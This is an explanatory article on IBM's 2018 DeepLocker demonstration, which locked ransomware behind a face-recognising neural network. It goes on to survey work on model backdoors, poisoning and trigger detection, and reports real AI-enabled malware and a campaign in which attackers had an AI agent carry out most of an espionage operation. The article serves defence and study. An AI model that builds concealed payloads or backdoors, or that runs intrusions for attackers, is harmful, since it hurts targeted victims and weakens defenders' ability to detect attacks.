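# Dhilung Kirat, IBM's DeepLocker team and their warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks

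## The 2018 demonstration and what the team warned of

DeepLocker is an experimental piece of malware, or malicious software, built by IBM Research. IBM security researchers Dhilung Kirat, Jiyong Jang and Marc Ph. Stoecklin presented it in August 2018 at Black Hat, a yearly computer security conference in Las Vegas. The program looked and worked like an ordinary video-conferencing application, but it contained a neural network, an AI model whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. When the network recognised one chosen person's face, the program released ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them.

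DeepLocker was a proof of concept, a working model that shows something is possible. The team used it to argue that attackers would soon build AI into their malware, and that defenders should study such malware before they encountered it.

### The three researchers

Kirat led the research, according to his IBM Research staff biography, *Dhilung Kirat*. He also led the research behind Watson for Cyber Security, an IBM product that applies AI to security analysts' work. According to the same biography, he received his doctorate in computer science in 2015 from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel advised him. He studied malware that hides its malicious behavior while someone is examining it, and DeepLocker is best understood as a continuation of that work.

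Stoecklin managed the group all three belonged to, Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence, at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. He has a doctorate from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and IBM's *Marc Ph. Stoecklin* describes him as leading the company's worldwide research on applying AI to security. Jang has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and worked on detecting advanced threats in computer networks. He now manages a team on AI supply chain security, as IBM Research's *Jiyong Jang* notes, and Kirat works with him in that field.

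Kirat and Jang (2018) promised a live demonstration in *DeepLocker*, the abstract of an hour-long talk on 9 August that listed Stoecklin as the third speaker. The fullest written account is a blog post that IBM (2018) published the day before the talk. Its writer refers to Kirat and Jang as colleagues, and SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* quoted it as Stoecklin's. Stoecklin also gave most of the interviews. eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat* paraphrased two technical remarks from Kirat. He explained that IBM had written custom code and trained the model beforehand, and he added that many applications already contain machine-learning models, so one more would not look out of place. The forecasts with dates attached came from Stoecklin and are not evidence of what Kirat expected.

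### Evasive malware before DeepLocker

Stoecklin's post presents DeepLocker as the latest step in a long contest over what analysts can see. Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, fixed patterns of code known from earlier infections. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, virus writers responded with polymorphic and metamorphic viruses, which alter their own code from copy to copy so that no fixed pattern matches. Later in the 1990s they began to encrypt the payload, the part of malware that does the damage, so that it was readable only in memory just before it ran. Defenders then introduced the sandbox, an isolated, often simulated computer on which they run a suspicious program and watch what it does. Encryption gives little protection there, because the program has to decrypt its payload to use it.

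In the 2000s, malware writers made their programs check whether the machine was a simulation or was running software typical of a sandbox, and stay harmless if so. Kirat's doctoral work addressed this kind of malware. In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) ran the same sample in several analysis systems and on "bare metal", a physical computer with no monitoring component inside for the malware to detect. Their system classed a program as evasive if it did harm on one machine but not on another. It identified 5,835 evasive programs among 110,005 recent samples, about 5 percent.

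Kirat's dissertation, *Scalable automated evasive malware analysis* (2015), put this method into a larger pipeline. One tool filtered incoming samples for new and relevant ones, and another extracted the signature of the trick each evasive sample used. He automated the work because analysts had been finding evasive malware largely by hand, while tens of thousands of new samples arrived every day.

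Stoecklin's post gives a much higher figure for evasion, 98 percent of samples, taken from a May 2018 SecurityWeek item. BareCloud counted programs whose behaviour measurably changed from one machine to another, while the 98 percent figure includes any use of evasive techniques, "to varying extents". BareCloud's figure is more clearly defined, but it is four years older and leaves out any evasive programs BareCloud missed.

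As sandboxes improved, attackers moved to malware that acts only against particular victims. Such malware has a trigger condition, which must be met before the payload runs. Stoecklin's example was Stuxnet, a worm that US and Israeli intelligence agencies deployed against a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, according to a Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management (2018). Stuxnet checked for one manufacturer's industrial control systems with certain hardware and software configurations. Because such a condition is written into the program, analysts can find it by reverse engineering, which means examining the program to work out what it does and whom it targets. SecurityWeek recalled that analysts eventually did this with Stuxnet after it had spread beyond its target, to the considerable embarrassment of the US government.

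Stoecklin wrote that even very recent targeted malware had predefined triggers that a skilled analyst could find in the code, configuration files or network traffic. Stuxnet had already selected its victims years earlier, so DeepLocker was new mainly because analysts couldn't read its code to learn whom it targeted. Kirat's older method of comparing a program's behavior on different machines would have been of little use against it, because a program triggered only by one person's face behaves the same on every analyst's machine, including bare-metal ones.

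### What the team showed

The team used WannaCry, ransomware that had spread around the world in 2017, as the payload. They hid it in a video-conferencing program, which served as the carrier application, the ordinary-looking software that carries the malware. Reuters reported that they used publicly available photos of a sample target. When someone launched the program, it passed snapshots from the camera to the neural network, and for nearly every user nothing else happened. When the target's face appeared, the network's output supplied the key that decrypted WannaCry, which then ran. Stoecklin told eWEEK that everything was inside the carrier application. Defenders often catch malware when it contacts an attacker's server for instructions or its payload, but this malware would not need to make that contact.

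According to IBM's post, an analyst who had only the AI model would struggle to learn what class of target it was for (such as faces or some other visual clue), which individual within that class would trigger it, and what the payload would then do. Besides faces, Stoecklin named voices, locations and features of the computer system as possible triggers. The IBM team suggested to SecurityWeek's reporter that a model could recognise a journalist by the writing style of the documents on the machine, and that a few more details, such as location and network address, would narrow the match to one person.

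Stoecklin asked his readers to imagine that millions of people had downloaded the infected program. As an example of how this could happen, the team told SecurityWeek about CCleaner, a computer-maintenance program that attackers had infected at its source and that millions of people then downloaded. The demonstration did not test this method of distribution. The speakers wrote in their abstract that antivirus engines and sandboxes failed to detect the disguised ransomware, but neither the abstract nor the blog post includes figures for how many tools they tried or how often the network misidentified a stranger as the target.

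To judge the team's forecasts, readers need to distinguish two kinds of attack. In an AI-aided attack, people use AI tools to prepare or carry out the attack, for example by having a model write deceptive e-mails, and the software that reaches the victim may contain no AI. In an AI-embedded attack, the malware itself contains an AI model, as DeepLocker does. Stoecklin's usual phrase in public, "AI-powered attacks", covers both, so readers have to work out which he meant. Even plenty of evidence for AI-aided attacks would not show whether anyone had built something like DeepLocker.

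### The warning in three claims

The team's central technical claim was that a neural network can conceal what an attacker intends. An analyst can read an ordinary trigger, such as an instruction to run the payload if this is the right machine. Stoecklin argued that the same condition is very hard to decipher once training has spread it across a deep network's weights, and that nobody can list every input that might set it off. He described the task as "almost impossible" in his post and in interviews, but the wording in the abstract, which appeared under all three names, is "extremely challenging". Only the milder wording allows for an analyst with enough time and ingenuity to succeed.

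The team expected such attacks soon because the components were freely available. DeepLocker combined open-source AI tools with evasion techniques that malware writers already used, and Stoecklin told SecurityWeek that attackers could "very easily and very quickly" turn such tools into weapons. Targeting as precise as Stuxnet's had until then required the resources of a state, but he believed it was now feasible in the civilian and commercial world. He wrote in the post that it was only a matter of time before criminals combined these tools and techniques, and that he would not be surprised if somebody already had. He was more definite in a Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management, saying that such an attack might already have taken place and that "we will see it two or three years from now."

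Stoecklin acknowledged to eWEEK that, at the time, IBM had seen no attacker using anything like DeepLocker. Reuters noted that nobody had reported catching malware that clearly relied on machine learning, and suggested that such programs might be too good to be caught. That explanation is hard to test, because the forecast could be right even if no cases were found. Stoecklin's remark to Reuters is more useful because it implies that defenders should have seen an example by about 2020 or 2021.

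Other specialists disagreed about the threat. Jon DiMaggio, a threat analyst at the security company Symantec, told Reuters that he "absolutely" believed attacks were heading this way and that detection would become much harder. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that criminals were already using machine learning to work more efficiently, but he doubted that it would give them substantially new techniques and expected existing defences to cope.

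Stoecklin also wrote that defenders could not wait until they found these attacks in use, and had to examine the virus first to make the "vaccine". According to the abstract, defenders likewise must understand how the malicious use of AI works to stay ahead.

### The malicious-use report of February 2018

"Malicious use" of AI was already a familiar phrase by then. Six months before the talk, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had surveyed the subject in a hundred pages. Its twenty-six authors included Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The others came from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a think tank) and several universities and companies. The work had begun with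 a workshop in Oxford in February 2017.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years (by early 2023). The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred instead to the coming decade and quoted the co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the next five to ten years.

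Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change the threats people face in three ways. First, existing threats would expand, because AI systems can do cheaply and at any scale what used to take skilled labour. Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a message tailored to that victim. If software does the research and writing, more people can mount such attacks, including against victims who were not worth the effort before. Second, new threats would appear, some because AI can do things that no human can, such as imitating a particular voice, and others because defenders' own AI systems have weaknesses. Third, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

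Their four recommendations read as follows in short form:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protection and harm. They should let this affect what they study, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application.
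- The field should adopt good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, computer security among them.
- A wider range of people and kinds of expertise should take part in the discussion.

The paper illustrates the threats with invented scenarios, which it does not call forecasts. In one, about a ransomware named WannaLaugh, researchers improve fuzzing, a way of finding software flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. They add neural networks that pick out promising states of a program. Large companies and some Western governments use the method to harden their systems. After a year or two, organised crime groups in eastern Europe adopt it too and keep supplying their ransomware with dozens of newly found flaws. WannaLaugh infects hundreds of millions of devices, mostly older phones, laptops and household gadgets, and tens of millions of people have to pay 300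 euros each. Software makers stop the epidemic by having healthy machines hunt down infected ones, but this wrecks millions more devices.

The name WannaLaugh clearly plays on WannaCry, the ransomware that IBM's team hid in its demonstration, but the scenario has little else in common with DeepLocker. The criminals use AI to find flaws, so the attack is AI-aided, and they hit everyone they can reach. One of the scenarios about physical attacks is a closer parallel. A cleaning robot slips into a government ministry and sweeps the floors with the other cleaning robots until its cameras detect the finance minister. It then drives up to her and explodes. Like DeepLocker, the robot does ordinary work around everyone else and attacks only when it recognizes its target.

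Of the traits expected in future attacks, DeepLocker best fits "finely targeted", though AI plays a different role in the targeting. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that AI makes it easier to find and study suitable victims, so attackers can be more selective. In DeepLocker, the attacker has already picked the victim, and the neural network recognises that person when the malware reaches them. Brundage and colleagues came closer to IBM's design when they discussed Stuxnet, observing that malware on computers cut off from outside networks cannot receive commands, and that AI might steer it where no human could.

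*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that attackers would be harder to identify because automation lets them stay away from the scene. SecurityWeek inferred that DeepLocker would make attribution almost impossible, but because analysts could not open the payload and study it for clues. The demonstration did not test this inference. The paper also predicted that attackers would exploit flaws in AI systems. DeepLocker does not exploit such flaws, since its network works as its makers intended.

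It is unknown whether the February report influenced the IBM team. Neither the abstract nor Stoecklin's post cites it. Silicon UK's *IBM DeepLocker Turns AI Into Hacking Weapon* (2018) compared the two, but the comparison was the reporter's own. The shared phrase "malicious use" is weak evidence of influence, because many in the security industry already expected AI to be used in attacks. Brundage and colleagues cited a survey in which 62 percent of attendees at an earlier Black Hat conference believed this would happen within twelve months. They had found no publicly documented case of such an attack, and they cautioned that it is seldom clear from a successful attack whether AI, human labour or simple automation was behind it.

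## Can a neural network hide what an attacker intends?

Ordinary targeted malware contains a written trigger condition, and an analyst who finds it learns whom the attacker was after. She can also edit the condition so that the payload runs anyway, and watch what it does in a sandbox. The IBM team designed DeepLocker to prevent both.

### From a written check to a key

DeepLocker replaces the written condition with a neural network. If the network only output yes or no, an analyst could still change the program to treat every output as a yes. The team therefore used the network's output to produce the decryption key. For anyone but the target, the output produces a wrong key, which turns the encrypted payload into gibberish. Editing the program doesn't help, because it doesn't contain the right key.

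The three layers of concealment in IBM's post (class of target, individual target and payload) reinforce one another. An analyst who works out that the program is looking for a face still doesn't know whose, and she can't decrypt the payload until she does. The team's strongest claim is that she can't even show that the program is malware, because all she has is a working video application, a neural network like those now in many applications, and a block of unreadable data.

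### Environmental keys and Gauss

A payload can be locked to its target's surroundings without AI. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) proposed programs that compute a decryption key from data they find around them instead of carrying one. The program runs that data, such as the names of machines on the local network, through a hash, a one-way function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Only the right name yields the right key, and an analyst can read the whole program without learning that name.

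Some of the uses they had in mind were harmless. An inventor with an idea for a smoke detector with a snooze alarm could search a patent database without revealing the idea to its owner. They also described a "directed virus", whose special instructions would be unreadable outside one company's network. They acknowledged that the whole approach was vulnerable to what cryptographers call a dictionary attack. An analyst controls everything the program observes, so she can feed it false information about its surroundings, trying one candidate after another until something decrypts.

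A real case turned up fourteen years later in Gauss, surveillance malware with an encrypted payload that the security company Kaspersky could not open. According to Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, the malware built its key from a pair of file and folder names on the victim's computer and put each pair through ten thousand rounds of hashing, which made every guess slow. After trying millions of combinations, Kaspersky's analysts published samples of the encrypted data and asked for help. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) reported that the key was 128 bits long. Kaspersky later described a second example, GrayFish, in *Equation Group Questions and Answers*. Its loader derived the key from the unique identifier of the victim's Windows folder, so the payload opened only on that machine.

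Gauss already had two of DeepLocker's three layers of concealment. Analysts could not learn which victim the attackers wanted or what the payload would do, but they could see what kind of thing Gauss was checking for. Its code accepted only a program whose name began with a special symbol, such as a tilde, or with a character from an extended set, such as Arabic or Hebrew.

### What the neural network adds

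When a key is made by hashing a folder name, changing one letter of the name produces a completely different key. This sensitivity makes hashing useless for faces, because two snapshots of the same person taken a second apart differ in thousands of pixels. A trained network, however, can give the same output for many different pictures of one person. This tolerance is AI's most solid contribution to DeepLocker, since it lets an attacker lock a payload to a person and not just to a machine.

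The network is also meant to hide the class of target, but the team's case for this is weaker. IBM's post makes the claim for an analyst who has the AI model "alone". A real analyst would have the whole program, and could see that it passes camera images to the network. The analyst would then only need to work out which visual cue matters, and in a video-conferencing program a face is the obvious first guess. If the attacker had started from a public face-recognition network, the analyst might also recognise its structure.

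Cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades and have good reasons to think that nobody can reverse a sound one. There are no comparable reasons to think a neural network will stay opaque, since its opacity lasts only until someone learns to interpret that network. DeepLocker's model was trained to recognise one person, so its weights must hold some information about that person's face. Neither the post nor the abstract by Kirat and Jang mentions an attempt to extract it.

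### Testing candidates

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer testing a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, so guessing keys is hopeless.

The analyst can show the program faces and let it compute the keys instead of guessing them herself. Suppose she suspects that the trigger condition is a face and has photographs of 10 million people who might be the target. At 1,000 photographs a second, she can test them all in about two hours and 47 minutes. Ten million is a little over 2²³, so the 128-bit key gives only about 23 bits of security against her. The number of plausible targets limits the secrecy, as does the length of the key.

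The calculation assumes quite a lot:

- She already suspects the program and has a copy of both the network and the encrypted payload.
- She has guessed the class of target correctly, and the target is among her 10 million.
- An ordinary photograph produces the same key as a live camera image.
- The face is the only ingredient of the key.
- She can tell when decryption has worked, which is usually easy, since working software looks nothing like random data.

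The first assumption is probably the most demanding, because nobody may ever start the search if the malware looks like a normal application to everyone. The third is more favourable to her than it looks, because a network that tolerates changes in lighting and angle will probably also tolerate an old passport photograph. Kaspersky's analysts had no such help with Gauss, where only an exact match would work. They also had no list of every folder name in the world, whereas large collections of faces do exist.

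The network's mistakes could also help the analyst. If it confuses one stranger in a million with the target, she could expect to open the payload after trying about a million random faces, or 17 minutes' work, without the target's photograph. She would learn what the payload does but not whom it was for. The mistakes would also be a problem for the attacker, because the ransomware would strike several strangers among several million users. Without a published error rate, nobody can say how easily an analyst could have opened DeepLocker's payload this way or how many strangers it would have struck.

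An attacker can enlarge the search by requiring several conditions at once, and the IBM team suggested adding location and network address. With 1,000 possible locations for each of 10 million faces, the same search takes about 116 days on one computer, or a little over a day on a hundred. Riordan and Schneier had illustrated this with machine names, noting that trying every group of three is easy within one company's network but not across the internet. Each extra condition also gives the attack another way to miss its target, for instance when the victim is travelling.

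### What the team measured, and how it hoped to catch such malware

The demonstration showed that the parts work together, but the claim that analysts could hardly reverse engineer the program was supported by argument rather than measurement. Neither the abstract nor the post describes a trial in which independent analysts tried to find the program's target, and neither gives a time or cost for doing so.

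The team's proposals for detection mostly focus on how software behaves rather than on the neural network. In its post, IBM recommends monitoring how applications behave across many users' devices and flagging a new application that does something unexpected. eWEEK described the same idea as looking for departures from a "known good baseline". This approach doesn't require understanding the trigger condition. For example, defenders could flag a video-conferencing program that starts encrypting thousands of documents without knowing whose face triggered it.

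The drawback of monitoring behaviour is that DeepLocker does little that looks suspicious until it recognises its target, since a video application is supposed to use the camera. The first odd behaviour comes on the target's own machine, after the payload has started. A fast monitor might still save most of the files from ransomware, but if the payload quietly copies a few documents, the alarm might come too late or not at all.

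IBM was also researching ways to deceive AI-powered malware into revealing or disabling itself. The sources don't explain how this would work against DeepLocker, but the candidate search above is one form of deception, because the analyst gives the program false information about its surroundings. The post also called for AI in detectors and for defences that go beyond fixed rules, but didn't explain how either would expose a payload that hadn't yet run.

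### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Much of the later research on hidden triggers concerns model backdoors, which are hidden behaviours inside an AI model that appear only on a chosen input. A backdoored loan-approval model, for instance, might approve any application that carries a secret mark. DeepLocker's network only has to recognise a face, and its output unlocks separate software that does the harm. Deleting that software would leave a harmless face recogniser, whereas a backdoored model has no separate payload to delete. The research is still relevant to the team's claim because in both cases a defender wants to find the trigger condition stored in the model's weights.

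The most striking result in the team's favour came from the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022). In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, they imagined a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan classifier, and proved that the firm could plant a backdoor the bank can't find. They gave two versions of the backdoor, with different guarantees.

The first works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Small changes to an application carry the signature, and the backdoored model responds to it. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This guarantee holds only against a bank that can query the model but not look inside it.

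The second version holds even if the bank has the complete network and all the training data. The firm follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The theorem assumes that the bank's detection method runs in a feasible (polynomial) time and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs cover only two kinds of learning: a method called random Fourier features, and simple random networks with one hidden layer.

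DeepLocker used a deep convolutional network, which neither of those proofs covers. Goldwasser and colleagues also asked whether a bank can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, whereas an analyst examining DeepLocker may already know that the network recognises something and want to find out what. So the theorem shows that information can be hidden in a network even from someone who reads every weight, but it doesn't show that this was true of the IBM team's network.

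### Finding hidden triggers

A recent theorem, however, limits what an attacker can hide by poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on labelled examples can teach a model a backdoor's trigger condition, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the condition by the same method. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning either.

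Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list, and the other on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, attackers installed the single-position rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. On the weighting rule, both sides did no better than chance. The theorem does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues because attackers insert them in other ways, such as through the random numbers used in training.

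DeepLocker's network also learned from examples, but the theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. For DeepLocker, those would be pictures of the target, and an analyst who had them and knew what they were would already have identified the target. Kaneko says that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain. His result removes a possible computational barrier for the defender, but not the lack of examples, which DeepLocker relies on.

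Some tools try to find a trigger without being given examples. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for poisoned training examples that a language model has memorised, and picks out recurring pieces of text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about one time in eighteen. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and a face under changing light is much more like those than like a fixed string of text.

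A different method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found the general kind of trigger but not the exact one. One test model had a backdoor that activated when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded the prompt. The method found the general idea of playing an archaic character, but none of its prompts activated the backdoor. On another model, whose trigger was a specially marked form of the word "deployment", it ranked a cluster of deployment-like phrases first. A comparable result against DeepLocker would reveal the class of target but not the individual, which would be valuable because an analyst needs the class before she can start testing candidates. However, all of these tools work on language models, and they may not carry over to a face recogniser.

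Once researchers know a trigger, they can often follow its effects inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal can cross the middle layers in a form that standard probes still classify as English, so a defender checking those layers for French would miss it. Both studies started with a known trigger, which an analyst of DeepLocker lacks.

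Checking the training data can also fail to reveal a hidden behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written all the lists for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. Without them, nothing in the training data ties the German to the name rather than to the task of listing numbers.

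The same thing happened with a small image classifier, which is closer to DeepLocker's network. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of digits and labelled them all as sevens. At first, the classifier labelled other digits with the patch as sevens 9.8 percent of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent. An auditor who tested only the doctored pictures would have badly underestimated their effect. This matters most to companies that train models on outside data. An analyst who finds DeepLocker on a computer has only the finished network, so she can't audit its training data.

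### How much of a network researchers can read

The team's claim that a deep network is a "black box" is about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. If researchers could read any network in full, an analyst could again look up the trigger condition.

Two leading groups have stepped back from that goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team now prefers work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and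 Anthropic uses some of them for monitoring, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which he presents as a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. In a preliminary audit of one large language model, he estimates that one main job per neuron accounts for about 90 percent of what the neurons respond to, and that only 2 to 4 percent remains unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons. He reports even better results for image networks, where nearly every neuron in the last layer of one well-known model became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the model's design.

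If Cammarata is right, then of the things DeepLocker conceals, the class of target is most at risk of discovery, because an analyst could see that the network's neurons respond to parts of faces. Identifying the specific person is harder. Even with a clear picture of the face the network responds to, the analyst would have to compare it with photographs of people she could identify.

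## Have attackers used AI as the team expected?

The IBM team forecast that attackers would soon build programs like DeepLocker from freely available parts. IBM's post listed three aims for the Black Hat talk, the first being to warn that such threats were "coming our way very soon". Stoecklin told Reuters, in a story that Insurance Journal (2018) also carried, that the team had "a lot of reason to believe this is the next big thing". The two or three years he had estimated ended in August 2021.

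Stoecklin also made a broader prediction in the post, writing that AI makes new scales and speeds of attack possible "by acting autonomously and adaptively". The demonstration did not go that far, because DeepLocker's network only recognised a face and ordinary software carried out the rest of the attack.

Ilia Kolochenko of High-Tech Bridge expected no substantially new techniques from AI and trusted existing defences to cope. He also told SecurityWeek that AI-based hacking tools were still "pretty far" from outperforming a criminal's brain. Defenders were adopting machine learning too, with a lot of success, so he saw "absolutely no reason for panic today". Five days after the talk, the antivirus maker G Data published a post headed "Interesting, but not yet a threat", although the company agreed that analysts would need new techniques.

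Two years later, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) judged machine learning "overhyped yet important" in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argued that attackers are generally rational and will adopt machine learning only where it is simpler, cheaper or more effective than the automation they already have. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage with a well-made worm that used no machine learning. Attackers would also need suitable data and people skilled in both hacking and machine learning, who were scarce.

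Buchanan and colleagues expected early gains in spear phishing and perhaps in finding software flaws. Further ahead, they saw a possible "game changer" in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They thought it unwise to rule out attackers having a usable system within a few years.

### No known attack of DeepLocker's own kind

No publicly documented attack has used malware that carries a neural network to recognise its victim and unlock its payload. Trend Micro's *Foreseeing a New Era*, an undated survey of criminal uses of machine learning, found only one publicised proof of concept for such malware, DeepLocker. MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' tools, describes a program discovered in July 2025 as the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack workflow (MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026)), but that program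 did not use AI to recognise anyone.

The nearest candidate from the forecast period is Emotet, malware that controlled a vast network of hijacked computers. It avoided infecting researchers' decoy machines or quickly removed itself from them. Buchanan and colleagues mention that some analysts suspected that machine learning helped it spot the decoys. Even if they were right, avoiding researchers is a different task from picking out one victim.

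The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because DeepLocker was designed to avoid detection. Someone might start by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that one has happened. If defenders would discover and publicise such an attack only one time in ten, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 47 percent. If they would do so four times in five, it should fall to about 17 percent.

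The number of attacks also matters. If there had been twenty attacks, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, the chance of all twenty staying hidden would be about 12 percent. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that intelligence services haven't carried out a few such attacks, but stronger evidence against a trend among criminals, which Stoecklin's post predicted.

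The payload also affects how likely an attack is to be discovered. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked and often call in investigators. A program that quietly copies documents may never be noticed, and SecurityWeek pointed out that one built to wipe the target's computer could also destroy the evidence.

Lack of demand could explain the absence of known attacks like DeepLocker just as well as successful hiding could. Most criminals want many victims, but DeepLocker is built to spare nearly everyone. A spy who knows which machine to attack can use an environmental key, as the makers of Gauss did without any AI. A payload locked to a face is most useful to someone who is targeting one particular person, doesn't know which computer that person uses, and can still get an infected application onto it. Few attackers are likely to be in that position.

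AI-aided attacks appeared within the team's time frame. According to Buchanan and colleagues, a criminal in 2019 used AI to imitate the voice of an energy company's chief executive and persuaded an employee to transfer $243,000, a fraud that needed no malware.

### Malware that calls on a language model

The program in MITRE's catalogue is LameHug. According to The Hacker News (2025), Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found it after receiving reports on 10 July 2025 of suspicious e-mails to government bodies. The e-mails came from a hijacked account and appeared to be from a ministry representative. Once installed, LameHug gathered basic information about the computer, searched the user's folders for documents and sent them to the attackers. A language model wrote the commands for these steps from plain-language descriptions. CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence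 to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, according to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). The notice does not give the number of victims.

Google tracks the same program as PromptSteal. In Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, the company's threat analysts called it the first malware they had observed querying a language model in live operations. They listed it with four other kinds of malware that had new AI features:

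| Malware | Role of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal (LameHug) | A model wrote commands for collecting documents | Used in real operations |
| QuietVault | AI tools already on the victim's computer searched it for passwords and similar secrets | Used in real operations |
| FruitShell | The malware carried text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in real operations |
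| PromptFlux | Google's Gemini model was to rewrite the malware's code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | A model wrote ransomware scripts while the program ran | Experimental |

The two experimental programs are poor evidence that attackers are using AI-enabled malware. PromptLock was a university prototype. PromptFlux was unfinished and could not yet break into a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts behind it. PromptFlux's makers wanted it to keep rewriting its own code, which polymorphic viruses had done without AI since around 1990.

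LameHug falls between an AI-aided and an AI-embedded attack. It used a model while it ran, but the model was on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike DeepLocker, it had to contact an outside service, whose operator could cut off access.

LameHug did disguise itself as a harmless application, an image generator, but its AI component made the attackers' intent easier to discover. The malware contained its requests to the model in ordinary English, and Google's analysts could tell from them which information and documents the attackers wanted. DeepLocker's neural network was meant to keep analysts from learning an attacker's intent.

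By the spring of 2026, attackers were also using AI for concealment, though in a much simpler way than IBM had imagined. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes two programs that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had padded both with harmless code to hide the malicious parts. One of them, LongStream, contained 32 separate checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. The other, CanFail, still had the model's comments in its code, including some that labelled blocks that did nothing. A third program, PromptSpy, used Gemini to interpret the screen of an Android phone and decide what to tap. Google found no apps containing PromptSpy in its own store.

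### Attacks run by AI agents

The larger change came from agents, AI models that plan and carry out many steps using software tools. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, from looking for weaknesses to copying data. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, described the case as apparently the first publicly known example of AI systems conducting such attacks on well-defended targets by themselves.

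According to Diaz Munoz (2025) in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, the attackers were Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and Anthropic traced four successful intrusions before it blocked their accounts. Diaz Munoz nevertheless concluded that AI-powered attacks were growing in scale but not in sophistication, and the IAPS memo noted that the operation's actual impact was unknown. The percentage comes from Anthropic, which made the model, and measures only how much of the work the AI did. People could leave nine steps in ten to an agent and still make the few decisions that determine the outcome. The case is good evidence that AI saved the attackers a lot of labour, but it doesn't show that they needed AI to break in.

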